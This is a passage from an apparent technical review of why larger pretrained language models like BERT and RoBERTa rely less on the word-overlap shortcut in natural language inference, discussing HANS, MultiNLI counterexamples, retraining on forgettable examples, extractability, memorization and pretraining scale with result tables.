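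In more recent tests, weighting examples without group labels did little to counter this shortcut. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains a new one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with ordinary training on MultiNLI's negation groups. For BERT, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% with Just Train Twice and 62.1% with ordinary training. For RoBERTa, it was 70.1% and 71.3%, respectively. Neither difference means much, because the worst group had only 87 pairs and scores varied by four or five points between seeds.

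Product of experts did better, reaching 71.3% for BERT and 77.0% for RoBERTa. It trains the model together with a fixed model that relies on the shortcut, so the model being trained gains little from learning the same shortcut. Adding group weights raised BERT's score by another two points and did not raise RoBERTa's, so repetition contributed little of the gain.

### Training again on forgettable examples

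For word overlap, the clearest gains come from a method that Rajaee and colleagues borrowed from Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. After the first round of fine-tuning, Rajaee and colleagues trained the model for three more passes on only the "forgettable" examples, the pairs that a simpler model never learned or later got wrong. The simplest model that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried, which ignores word order, picked out 63,390 of these pairs, about 16% of MultiNLI.

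The second round raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.3 points. A second round on 63,390 random pairs gave 63.6% on HANS, so the gain did not come from longer training. BERT-base's own forgettable examples gave a smaller gain, to 68.9%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that a weaker model memorizes less, so the examples it fails on are better evidence of its shortcuts.

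Larger models started higher and also improved. XLNet-large, a pretrained model from 2019, rose from 76.1% to 83.1%, a gain of 7.0 points, compared with 7.6 for BERT-base. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the second round on two other challenge sets. FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model checks a claim against the evidence or guesses from the claim alone.

| Model | PAWS, Quora part | FEVER-Symmetric |
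|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5 → 48.8 | 57.7 → 61.0 |
| BERT-large | 36.0 → 54.4 | 59.7 → 67.8 |
| XLNet-base | 37.1 → 55.2 | 63.9 → 67.8 |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 → 65.2 | 68.8 → 75.3 |

On FEVER-Symmetric, the large models gained more than the base ones, as expected if they learn more from each counterexample. On PAWS, XLNet-base gained slightly more than XLNet-large, and every score stayed below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Some of the PAWS gain may therefore come from models giving that answer more often.

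Similarly, on HANS, BERT-base could already separate entailment from non-entailment pairs before the second round, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. Afterwards, the best threshold was the usual 0.5. Part of the gain therefore came from making the model less likely to predict entailment, not from teaching it new grammar.

Training on the forgettable examples in the second round repeats counterexamples and also leaves out most of the pairs that support the shortcut, so it is closer to subsetting. Across MultiNLI, the average word overlap, measured as a share of all the words in both sentences, is 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the averages are 0.26 and 0.30, so high overlap becomes a weak sign of non-entailment.

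Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer a theoretical reason why hard examples tend to be counterexamples. In a simplified network, let α be the share of examples that support the shortcut, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut feature and the intended one. If

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

then early in training the network's expected output is right on every supporting example and wrong on every counterexample, however clear the intended feature is. A score based on loss therefore finds the counterexamples but cannot tell the instructive ones from the confusing ones. Fazla and Hashemi score the two features separately. With this method, ordinary training on a selected 10% of Waterbirds beat ordinary training on all of it by 11.3 points of worst-group accuracy.

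The hard examples were useful only after the model had learned the task. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues skipped the first round and trained BERT-base only on its own 17,748 forgettable pairs, it scored 49.6% on MultiNLI and 37.9% on HANS. Training on the same number of random pairs gave 74.7% and 50.8%.

The second round brought no improvement on three other tests, including a set of MultiNLI pairs that a model cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy on that set rose only when the simpler model that picked the examples was trained on the hypotheses alone, and it then went from 76.5% to 78.0%.

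### When repetition teaches the rule

Repeating an example changes what a model learns only while the model still has loss on that example. Small models cannot fit every example, so some loss remains throughout training. Once a large model has memorized an example, there is no loss left to reduce, and more repetition doesn't help. This fits the findings that three extra passes over forgettable examples helped and that upsampling on CelebA stopped working over long training.

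The number and variety of the counterexamples also matter. A model can memorize 56 pictures more easily than 1,521 sentence pairs, and repeating examples adds no new ones. Repetition can't help when the data contains no counterexamples, a limit that LaBonte and colleagues note for their own methods.

Balancing the full-overlap pairs in MultiNLI would mean weighting each counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut by about 8, since McCoy and colleagues counted about eight supporting pairs for every counterexample. The weight on Waterbirds was 62, so training updates should be less erratic on MultiNLI. But about half of the MultiNLI counterexamples also fit the dropped-negation shortcut, and repeating them would strengthen that shortcut.

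None of these experiments repeated only the word-overlap counterexamples in models of several sizes. The closest test repeated the forgettable pairs, which raised accuracy on HANS by about the same amount for a base model and a large one. Repetition therefore did not clearly widen the larger model's lead, although the larger model should gain more from extra exposure if the counterexample explanation is right.

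## Why would a larger pretrained model learn more from so few examples?

The best-supported answer is that more pretraining makes the intended feature easier to use, so fewer counterexamples are enough to make a model rely on it. Ordinary fine-tuning also helps explain why a few hundred pairs can matter. It repeats each counterexample many times, and the counterexamples gain influence because the model keeps getting them wrong after it has fitted most other pairs. But this happens in models of every size, so it doesn't explain why a larger model should learn more from them.

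### How much influence 727 pairs have

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned their base models in batches of 32 pairs, so one pass through MultiNLI's 392,702 pairs took 12,272 updates. One of the 727 counterexamples appeared about every 17 updates, and roughly 94% of batches contained none. Over 20 passes, the model processed each counterexample 20 times, or counterexamples 14,540 times in total. The researchers trained the large models in batches of 16, so a counterexample appeared about every 34 updates, but each pass took twice as many updates.

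Each pair's influence depends on how well the model already handles it. The training loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model's score for that label rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, so 1 − p measures how hard the pair pushes on the score. A pair with p = 0.99 pushes with a strength of 0.01, and a counterexample with p = 0.1 pushes with a strength of 0.9. The table applies this to MultiNLI with made-up probabilities.

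| Stage of training | p on the other 391,975 pairs | p on the 727 counterexamples | Counterexamples' share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Other pairs partly fitted | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| Other pairs well fitted | 0.99 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Other pairs almost perfectly fitted | 0.999 | 0.10 | 63% |

In real training the share would rise more slowly, because MultiNLI has many other difficult pairs that also keep a high loss.

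A larger share of the push is still not enough to remove the shortcut. Suppose a model cannot tell the full-overlap pairs apart and gives them all the same probability q of entailment. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 2,158 of them push the entailment score up with strength 1 − q and 261 push it down with strength q. The two sides balance when

2,158 (1 − q) = 261 q, so q = 2,158 / 2,419 ≈ 0.89

Each counterexample then pushes about eight times as hard as each supporting pair, and the counterexamples account for at least 70% of the remaining loss on these pairs. But the model still predicts entailment for all of them, and more passes will not change that or reduce the loss further unless the model finds something that separates the two kinds of pair. That could be the grammar of the sentences or accidental details of individual pairs, which would amount to memorizing them.

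### When BERT learns the counterexamples

BERT-base learns these pairs late. In Tu and colleagues' runs, its accuracy on MultiNLI's development set levelled off after about three passes, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found the same order in their own BERT runs, and a similar but smaller effect on PAWS.

Tu and colleagues also tracked the non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI with an overlap of at least 80%, which resemble the misleading half of HANS. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes to get close to zero, longer than the average loss. Accuracy on development pairs of the same kind levelled off around pass 10, compared with about pass 5 for all pairs. Rajaee and colleagues found 6,350 such pairs in only a sixth of the corpus, far more than the 727 strict counterexamples. The curves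 therefore show that BERT learns high-overlap exceptions late, but not how quickly it learns the 727.

Early stopping based on in-distribution accuracy can therefore end training before the model has learned the exceptions. Tu and colleagues draw this conclusion, although they chose their own checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy.

The number of passes isn't the only factor, though, since Bhargava and colleagues' own program did better on HANS after four passes than Tu and colleagues did with up to 20. The published curves cover only BERT-base, so they cannot show whether larger models learn the exceptions sooner.

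### How easily a model can find the intended feature

BERT fails on most of the misleading HANS pairs even though its internal representations contain much of the information it needs. Earlier researchers trained small classifiers on these representations, and the classifiers correctly identified who does what to whom in a sentence more than 90% of the time. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that a fine-tuned model's choice of feature depends on how easily it can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut.

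They measure extractability in bits, much as Jha and colleagues measured the difficulty of their rules, and call the measure minimum description length (MDL). A feature's labels go out in blocks, and after each block a classifier trained on everything sent so far helps to compress the next. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, the later blocks cost few bits. The relative extractability of the intended feature t compared with the shortcut feature s is

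MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A higher ratio means that the intended feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets in which a model has to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the intended feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical and fits both rules. The counterexample "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is ungrammatical, though the noun before the verb is still singular. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences on which the two rules agreed, and the researchers then introduced counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%.

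For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model scored almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned the intended rule without any counterexamples.

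These correlations may partly reflect how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. For the grammar datasets, they estimated MDL(t) by training a classifier to separate counterexamples from supporting examples, which is also what the fine-tuned model has to learn. The correlations may therefore show little more than that a distinction that is easy to learn from many examples is also easy to learn from few. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also compared features within each model, not models of different sizes, so their work offers a mechanism but does not show that larger models benefit from it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with rewards also favors more extractable features.

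Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, come closer to testing the effect of scale. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the".

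In the basic version of each task, both rules fitted every training example. In three other versions, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples fitted only the linguistic rule. The test sentences also fitted only the linguistic rule, and they came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not pass by recognising a template. The table shows where the models switched, with all 20 tasks combined.

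| Pretraining text (words) | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never, up to 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | already partly at 0% |

In the task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words learned the linguistic rule reliably only when 1% of the training examples were counterexamples. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 examples out of 10,000.

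More pretraining mainly changed which feature the models preferred. When only one feature predicted the label, nearly all the models could learn it, including most of those pretrained on little text. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the syntactic features poorly. These results fit Min and colleagues' Missed Connection Hypothesis, that BERT has much of the grammar HANS requires but does not apply it to inference.

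Of the evidence on language models, this comes closest to testing the counterexample explanation, because it varies both the pretraining and the number of counterexamples. But Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller models for the smaller text collections, to prevent overfitting, so some of the trend may come from model size. MultiNLI's 0.19% of counterexamples falls in the range where the model pretrained on a billion words switched rules, but this match means little because deciding whether one sentence follows from another is much harder than spotting a verb form. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer harder features.

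A large amount of pretraining doesn't guarantee the right preference either. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous MultiNLI examples in the prompts of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The base model, davinci, tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 tended to follow entailment, possibly because its extra training included similar tasks.

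### Shortcut saturation in small transformers

The arithmetic on MultiNLI suggests that a shortcut might help a model learn the intended rule. If the model quickly fits the examples that support the shortcut, their gradients shrink, and the counterexamples then have more influence. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) calls this shortcut saturation and studies it in small transformers without pretraining.

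Their models read five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and had to decide whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. The training set had 16,384 sequences, and the shortcut gave the right answer on 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The test used 2,048 sequences on which the shortcut was always wrong. The models had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which are components that determine how much each position in the input draws on each of the others. The table shows the percentage of 30 random seeds in which a model got every test sequence right at some point in training.

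| Model | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

When 90% of the data supported the shortcut, nearly all the one-layer models learned it and never stopped using it. The two-layer models also learned it first, but most later switched to the true rule.

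Chou and Hoang compared the gradients from supporting examples and counterexamples at the end of training. In the one-layer, one-head models trained on 90% supporting examples, the gradient from the counterexamples was 8.8 times as large as that from the supporting examples and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. If each gradient is an average over its group, the two groups nearly cancel, because there are nine supporting examples for every counterexample. This is close to the balance calculated for MultiNLI. In the two-layer, two-head models, the ratio averaged 16.8, though it varied widely between seeds, and the gradients no longer opposed each other in the runs that learned the true rule. The growing influence of the counterexamples was therefore not enough without a way to represent the true rule, which a second layer usually provided in this task.

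The result at 50% is a reason not to apply these findings directly to language. Half the training examples were counterexamples, yet no two-layer, two-head model succeeded. Chou and Hoang argue that no strong shortcut formed, so the counterexamples never gained extra influence. Another possible reason is that a model gets almost no partial clues about whether a sum is odd or even. Knowing four of the five numbers doesn't help it predict the answer, so training has little to improve on step by step. In language, even a rough grasp of a sentence's meaning improves a model's guesses about entailment. The failure at 50% is therefore no reason to expect that balancing language data would do harm.

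Other limits come from the experiments themselves:

- The effect of depth reversed in a variant with three possible answers, where a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of seeds and the best two-layer model in 27%. In an easier variant with a smaller range of numbers, two-layer, two-head models succeeded in every seed even at 50%.
- Success did not always last. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head models solved the test at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance.
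- Even at 90%, counterexamples are far more common than in MultiNLI.
- The analysis of gradients and attention heads is correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge.

The task is useful because the researchers know exactly what the shortcut and the true rule are, and can show that the same data lead one model to rely on the shortcut but not another. It doesn't show whether a pretrained BERT would rely on the shortcut, or whether larger language models differ from smaller ones in the same way.

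### The attention heads behind word overlap

To find out how BERT moves beyond the shortcut, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for smaller networks inside a version fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They switched off attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and searched for the sets of remaining heads that best reproduced the full model's predictions. With half of its components removed, the model stayed within about three points of its original MultiNLI accuracy. With 70% removed, it still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but failed nearly all the misleading HANS pairs. BERT-small, which was trained separately, had roughly the same results in Bhargava and colleagues' tests.

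Nine of BERT's 144 heads survived in all of these networks. Four of them connect words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, which a model needs to do to detect overlap. The same nine heads also survived when Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a version of the model saved just before its HANS accuracy began to rise. They call these heads the heuristic core.

Removing these heads made the model less robust. If they served only the shortcut, removing them should have made it more robust. The table gives accuracy in percent on MultiNLI and on four kinds of misleading HANS pair.

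| Heads removed | MultiNLI | Swapped subject and object | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| One core head in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Three core heads | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

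BERT therefore also uses the heads that detect repeated words to get these pairs right. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple overlap features, then adds heads that use them to compute something more complex. As HANS accuracy rose during fine-tuning, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on HANS grew much larger, while the smallest one that could do so on MultiNLI stayed about the same size.

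This differs from Chou and Hoang's successful models, where attention moved away from the largest number as the true rule took over. In BERT, the shortcut's components stay and become part of the solution. Five of the nine heads also appeared in every network that Bhaskar and colleagues found in a BERT fine-tuned on Quora question pairs, which suggests that pretraining had already made them sensitive to repeated words. If so, word overlap is easy to extract from the start, and the model has to build its handling of grammar on top of it.

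A larger model might learn more from the same counterexamples partly because it has more heads available for this extra work. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this by comparing model sizes. They found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters might generalize differently.

### A rule or stored cases?

A model can reduce its loss on the counterexamples by learning the intended rule or by memorizing each one as an exception. Memorized exceptions would not help the model on HANS, because HANS contains none of the training pairs. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same kind of model can do either, depending on what its inputs contain.

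Researchers gave a simple classifier an intended feature that always predicted the label and an easier-to-learn shortcut feature that was right on 90% of the training examples. With only these two features, the classifier first learned the shortcut, which fit most of the examples, and then had to learn the intended feature to fit the rest. It classified new examples correctly whether or not the shortcut was right. When the researchers added random noise unique to each example, the classifier used the noise to identify the exceptions instead. Its training loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed it to learn the intended feature, and it failed on new examples where the shortcut was wrong.

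They prove this for linear classifiers trained on a very large dataset with enough noise features, where the shortcut is also fast to learn and right on more than 50.1% of the training examples. The classifier's accuracy on new examples approaches 100% without the noise, but with it, the predictions follow the shortcut almost everywhere outside the training set. Sagawa and colleagues similarly argue that extra capacity makes exceptions easy to memorize, but here the noise in the inputs lets the classifier memorize them. Sentence pairs also contain such noise, because the exact words of each pair are nearly unique. Whether a pretrained model learns anything from the counterexamples therefore depends on whether the grammar is easier to use than these accidental details, which is where extractability should matter.

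Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorization using self-influence, which measures how much a model's probability for the correct label on a training example depends on having trained on that example. A model that has learned the rule should do nearly as well without training on the example. On Waterbirds, self-influence was higher for the rare groups than for the common ones, so the model relied more on memory for birds on the wrong background. Measuring self-influence on MultiNLI's 727 counterexamples in models of several sizes would directly test whether larger models memorize fewer of them.

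In image models, part of this memory may be concentrated in a few places. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that zeroing the one to three ResNet-50 channels with the largest weights or gradients changed accuracy on the Waterbirds training pictures by up to 12.0 points in the rare groups and at most 2.2 points in the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable, which the researchers take as a sign that these channels store particular pictures rather than general knowledge about birds.

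However, the model had memorized only part of the rare groups. Before any channels were removed, it correctly classified 47.8% of the training pictures of landbirds on water and 35.7% of the test pictures. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 69.6% and 57.0%. Memorization could explain the gap of about 12 or 13 points in each group, but the model got many of the remaining pictures wrong.

BERT seems to have both generalized from the high-overlap exceptions in MultiNLI and memorized some of them. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy on HANS and on high-overlap development pairs it had never trained on rose until about the tenth pass through the training data, so it was not only memorizing. For at least five more passes, its training loss on the exceptions kept falling while its accuracy on the development pairs did not improve, as one would expect if it was memorizing the rest.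 Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models do not overfit more to these pairs.

BERT also seems to learn several partial skills rather than a single rule about word order. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed half the model's components with different random seeds, one of the resulting networks correctly classified 41.4% of the pairs with a swapped subject and object but only 18.0% of those with a clause after "if". Another got 19.5% and 50.2%. Separate skills would help explain why a gain on one HANS heuristic often fails to carry over to the others.

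## Could the advantage lie in the pretrained model instead?

Larger models might understand sentence structure better after pretraining and so resist the shortcut even without counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) had already suggested that pretraining on large amounts of data improves robustness. Much of the ability to resist the shortcut does seem to come from pretraining, but the models make little use of it without counterexamples.

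### Reliance on overlap in three tasks

Bandel and colleagues make the fullest case for looking at the pretrained model. They fine-tuned base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, and of RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a Google model pretrained to spot replaced words) on Quora Question Pairs. They ran each model six times and report the median after one and six passes through the data.

Their third task is reading comprehension on SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with passages that don't always contain the answer. A model can take a shortcut by calling a question answerable whenever the question's words appear in the passage. No challenge set existed for this shortcut, so Bandel and colleagues built one, called ALSQA. Trained annotators took questions that shared few words with their passage and rewrote them in the passage's words without changing the meaning. One passage places the Colorado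 Desert at the border with Arizona and the Mojave Desert at the border with Nevada. It contains the answer to "What borders with the state of Nevada?" but not to "What is at the south border with Arizona?" The set has 365 questions, about half of them answerable.

Their measure of reliance on the shortcut, HEUR, is a difference between two accuracies:

HEUR = accuracy where the shortcut is right − accuracy where it is wrong

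A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100. The table gives the results on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, in percent, with the average of the two accuracies added in the last column.

| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment | HEUR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59 |
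| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 55 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 91 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 53 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96 |

The large version has the lower HEUR every time. But random guessing has a HEUR of zero, so a low score can mean that a model has dropped the shortcut without learning anything to replace it. BERT-base after six passes has a slightly better HEUR than RoBERTa-base, but its average accuracy is 53%, barely above guessing, compared with 87% for RoBERTa-base.

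Model size helped less on paraphrase identification. The large models always got more of the non-paraphrases right, but their HEUR was worse than the base models' in two of the four comparisons. ELECTRA-large did best, with 56.6% overall, but a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score higher.

On ALSQA, the small, base and large versions of ELECTRA recognized 31.4%, 53.7% and 71.4% of the unanswerable questions after one pass, while all three got about 90% of the answerable ones right. Five more passes added about one point. Accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 itself also rose from 72.3% to 83.5% to 90.3% as ELECTRA grew, so the larger models were much better at reading on this task. Bandel and colleagues stress that ordinary test accuracy hides the benefit of size, which is true for MultiNLI, where it differs by only a point or two, but not for SQuAD 2.0.

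### The test on improbable sentences

To find out whether the gap between sizes starts in pretraining, Bandel and colleagues tested the models without fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from the newest Wikipedia articles in June 2022, which none of the models could have seen. Three versions of GPT-2 scored how probable each sentence was. The researchers kept the most and least probable fifths, and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted each word in these sentences when it was hidden.

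The measure is perplexity, which for a sentence of n words is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ) )

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
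| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the reductions were 8% and 33%. Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger pretrained models are better mainly on rare material. They speculate that this skill later helps the models learn from rare training examples, such as pairs on which the shortcut fails.

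The contrast comes partly from the measure. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a model that starts at 2.5 has little room to improve. In average loss per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the large BERT improved on the base one by about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and the large RoBERTa by about 10% and 15%. The larger models still gain more on improbable sentences, but about one and a half times as much rather than four times. Among the miniature BERTs, the relative gains in perplexity were similar on both kinds of sentence.

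An improbable sentence also differs from a counterexample. A Wikipedia sentence may be improbable because it contains an unusual name, whereas "The lawyer visited the doctors" is an ordinary sentence that doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer". And since the test involved no fine-tuning, it can't show that any model learns more from a rare example. They suggest that larger models can memorize more, which helps with a long tail of rare cases. But in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, extra room for memorization worsened performance on the rare groups.

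### Where the two explanations conflict

Bandel and colleagues accept Tu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn from the counterexamples, and ask whether the capacity to do so exists before fine-tuning or emerges during it. Read this way, the two explanations are compatible, because pretraining may be what lets a model learn from a few counterexamples. The experiments on extractability also suggest this. The counterexample explanation does conflict with the stronger claim that counterexamples hardly matter.

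The claims lead to different predictions in three situations. The table shows what each predicts for the larger model's lead on a challenge set. It also includes a fourth possibility, that larger models are more robust because they are better at the task in general.

| Explanation | No counterexamples | A few counterexamples | Pretrained weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Lead disappears | Lead grows with their number | Lead shrinks, if learning from them means changing those weights |
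| Pretraining | Lead remains | Lead is much the same at any number | Lead remains |
| Pretraining makes counterexamples go further | Lead is small or absent | Lead appears after very few | Lead remains if the trainable part sees counterexamples |
| General skill | Lead follows in-distribution accuracy | Lead follows in-distribution accuracy | Lead follows in-distribution accuracy |

### When the counterexamples are absent

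Larger models lose most of their lead when the counterexamples are removed from the fine-tuning data. After Reif and Schwartz removed them, RoBERTa-large got only 2.9% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right, so a smaller model could hardly do worse. In the removal experiments by Tu and colleagues, its edge was too small to be strong evidence. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

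This is strong evidence against pretraining as an explanation of how models behave, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa-large had lost the relevant knowledge, because a network can represent a feature without using it in its answers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) demonstrated this with a method called deep feature reweighting. The method trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its output layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the new layer can only use what the network already represents.

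In one version, they removed the rare groups from the first-stage data, so only the new output layer was trained on counterexamples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before retraining the output layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 |
| MultiNLI (negation shortcut) | 66.0 | 73.0 |

On Waterbirds, a network trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background could therefore classify such pictures almost as well as one trained with them. Kirichenko and colleagues separately tested a similar network on the birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on pictures with the grey background.

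On MultiNLI, the network scored 66.0% without the rare groups and 65.9% with them, although removing them sharply reduced accuracy on the other three datasets. The description of this variant names the groups removed from those three datasets but not from MultiNLI, so the 66.0% is hard to interpret.

For Waterbirds, the intended features came mostly from pretraining. The networks had learned to recognize objects on ImageNet, and one of them reached 88.7% with only its output layer trained on Waterbirds. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9%, even after its output layer was retrained. On CelebA, however, a network trained from scratch reached 85.0%, compared with 73.1% for the ImageNet features alone. The intended feature can therefore come from either pretraining or ordinary training on the task.

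However, a network without pretraining may never learn a hard feature if an easy one always works. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely, and their features were about as useful for telling cars from trucks as those of a network trained on digits alone (61.4%). Grammar is much harder to learn than word overlap, which is one reason to think pretraining matters more for HANS than for pictures.

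The same method could show whether RoBERTa-large still represents the relevant grammar after the deletion. Researchers would train a new output layer on balanced full-overlap pairs and check whether accuracy on HANS recovers. None of these studies included that test for word overlap.

### When there are only a few

Rajaee and colleagues tested whether BERT favours entailment before fine-tuning. They placed a hidden word between premise and hypothesis and had BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". BERT got 57.5% of the entailment pairs in HANS and 53.1% of the non-entailment pairs right, so it had neither a strong bias nor much skill. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it got 98.3% and 3.3% right, and after fine-tuning on 512, it got 100% and 0.1% right. A random sample of 512 MultiNLI pairs would contain about one strict counterexample.

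The shortcut therefore comes from fine-tuning, as Rajaee and colleagues conclude, and it appears almost immediately. When they balanced the examples by overlap and label, accuracy on the non-entailment pairs at the largest size was 15.8% instead of 0.1%, but accuracy varied between runs by about as much as that difference.

A stronger pretrained model did much better on little data. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 1,024 MultiNLI pairs. It scored 57.5% on HANS when the pairs were chosen at random and 67.8% when they were chosen for diversity, where chance is 50%. A random sample of that size would contain about two strict counterexamples, though also more pairs with nearly full overlap. This is the best sign in these experiments that a strong pretrained model needs very little evidence against the shortcut, but the comparison with BERT isn't clean because the training methods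 also differed.

The larger models' lead also changes with the number of passes over the training data, which a fixed advantage in the pretrained weights would not explain. In the HANS results of Bandel and colleagues, BERT-large led BERT-base by 9 points in average accuracy after one pass and by about 23 after six. RoBERTa-large led RoBERTa-base by 36 points after one pass and by 9 after six. RoBERTa-base seems to learn most of what RoBERTa-large learns, but more slowly, while BERT-base gains little from the extra passes. RoBERTa-large's lead after six passes was also limited because its accuracy was close to 100%.

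### When the pretrained weights are frozen

Freezing the pretrained weights comes closest to testing what a model gains from pretraining. Bhargava and colleagues did this by inserting adapters, which are small trainable layers, into every layer of the frozen network. They expected this to protect the model's general knowledge of language from the biases in MultiNLI. The table compares adapters with ordinary fine-tuning, in percent, and each adapter figure comes from a single run.

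| Model | MultiNLI, adapters | HANS, adapters | MultiNLI, fine-tuned | HANS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.6 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 57.2 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
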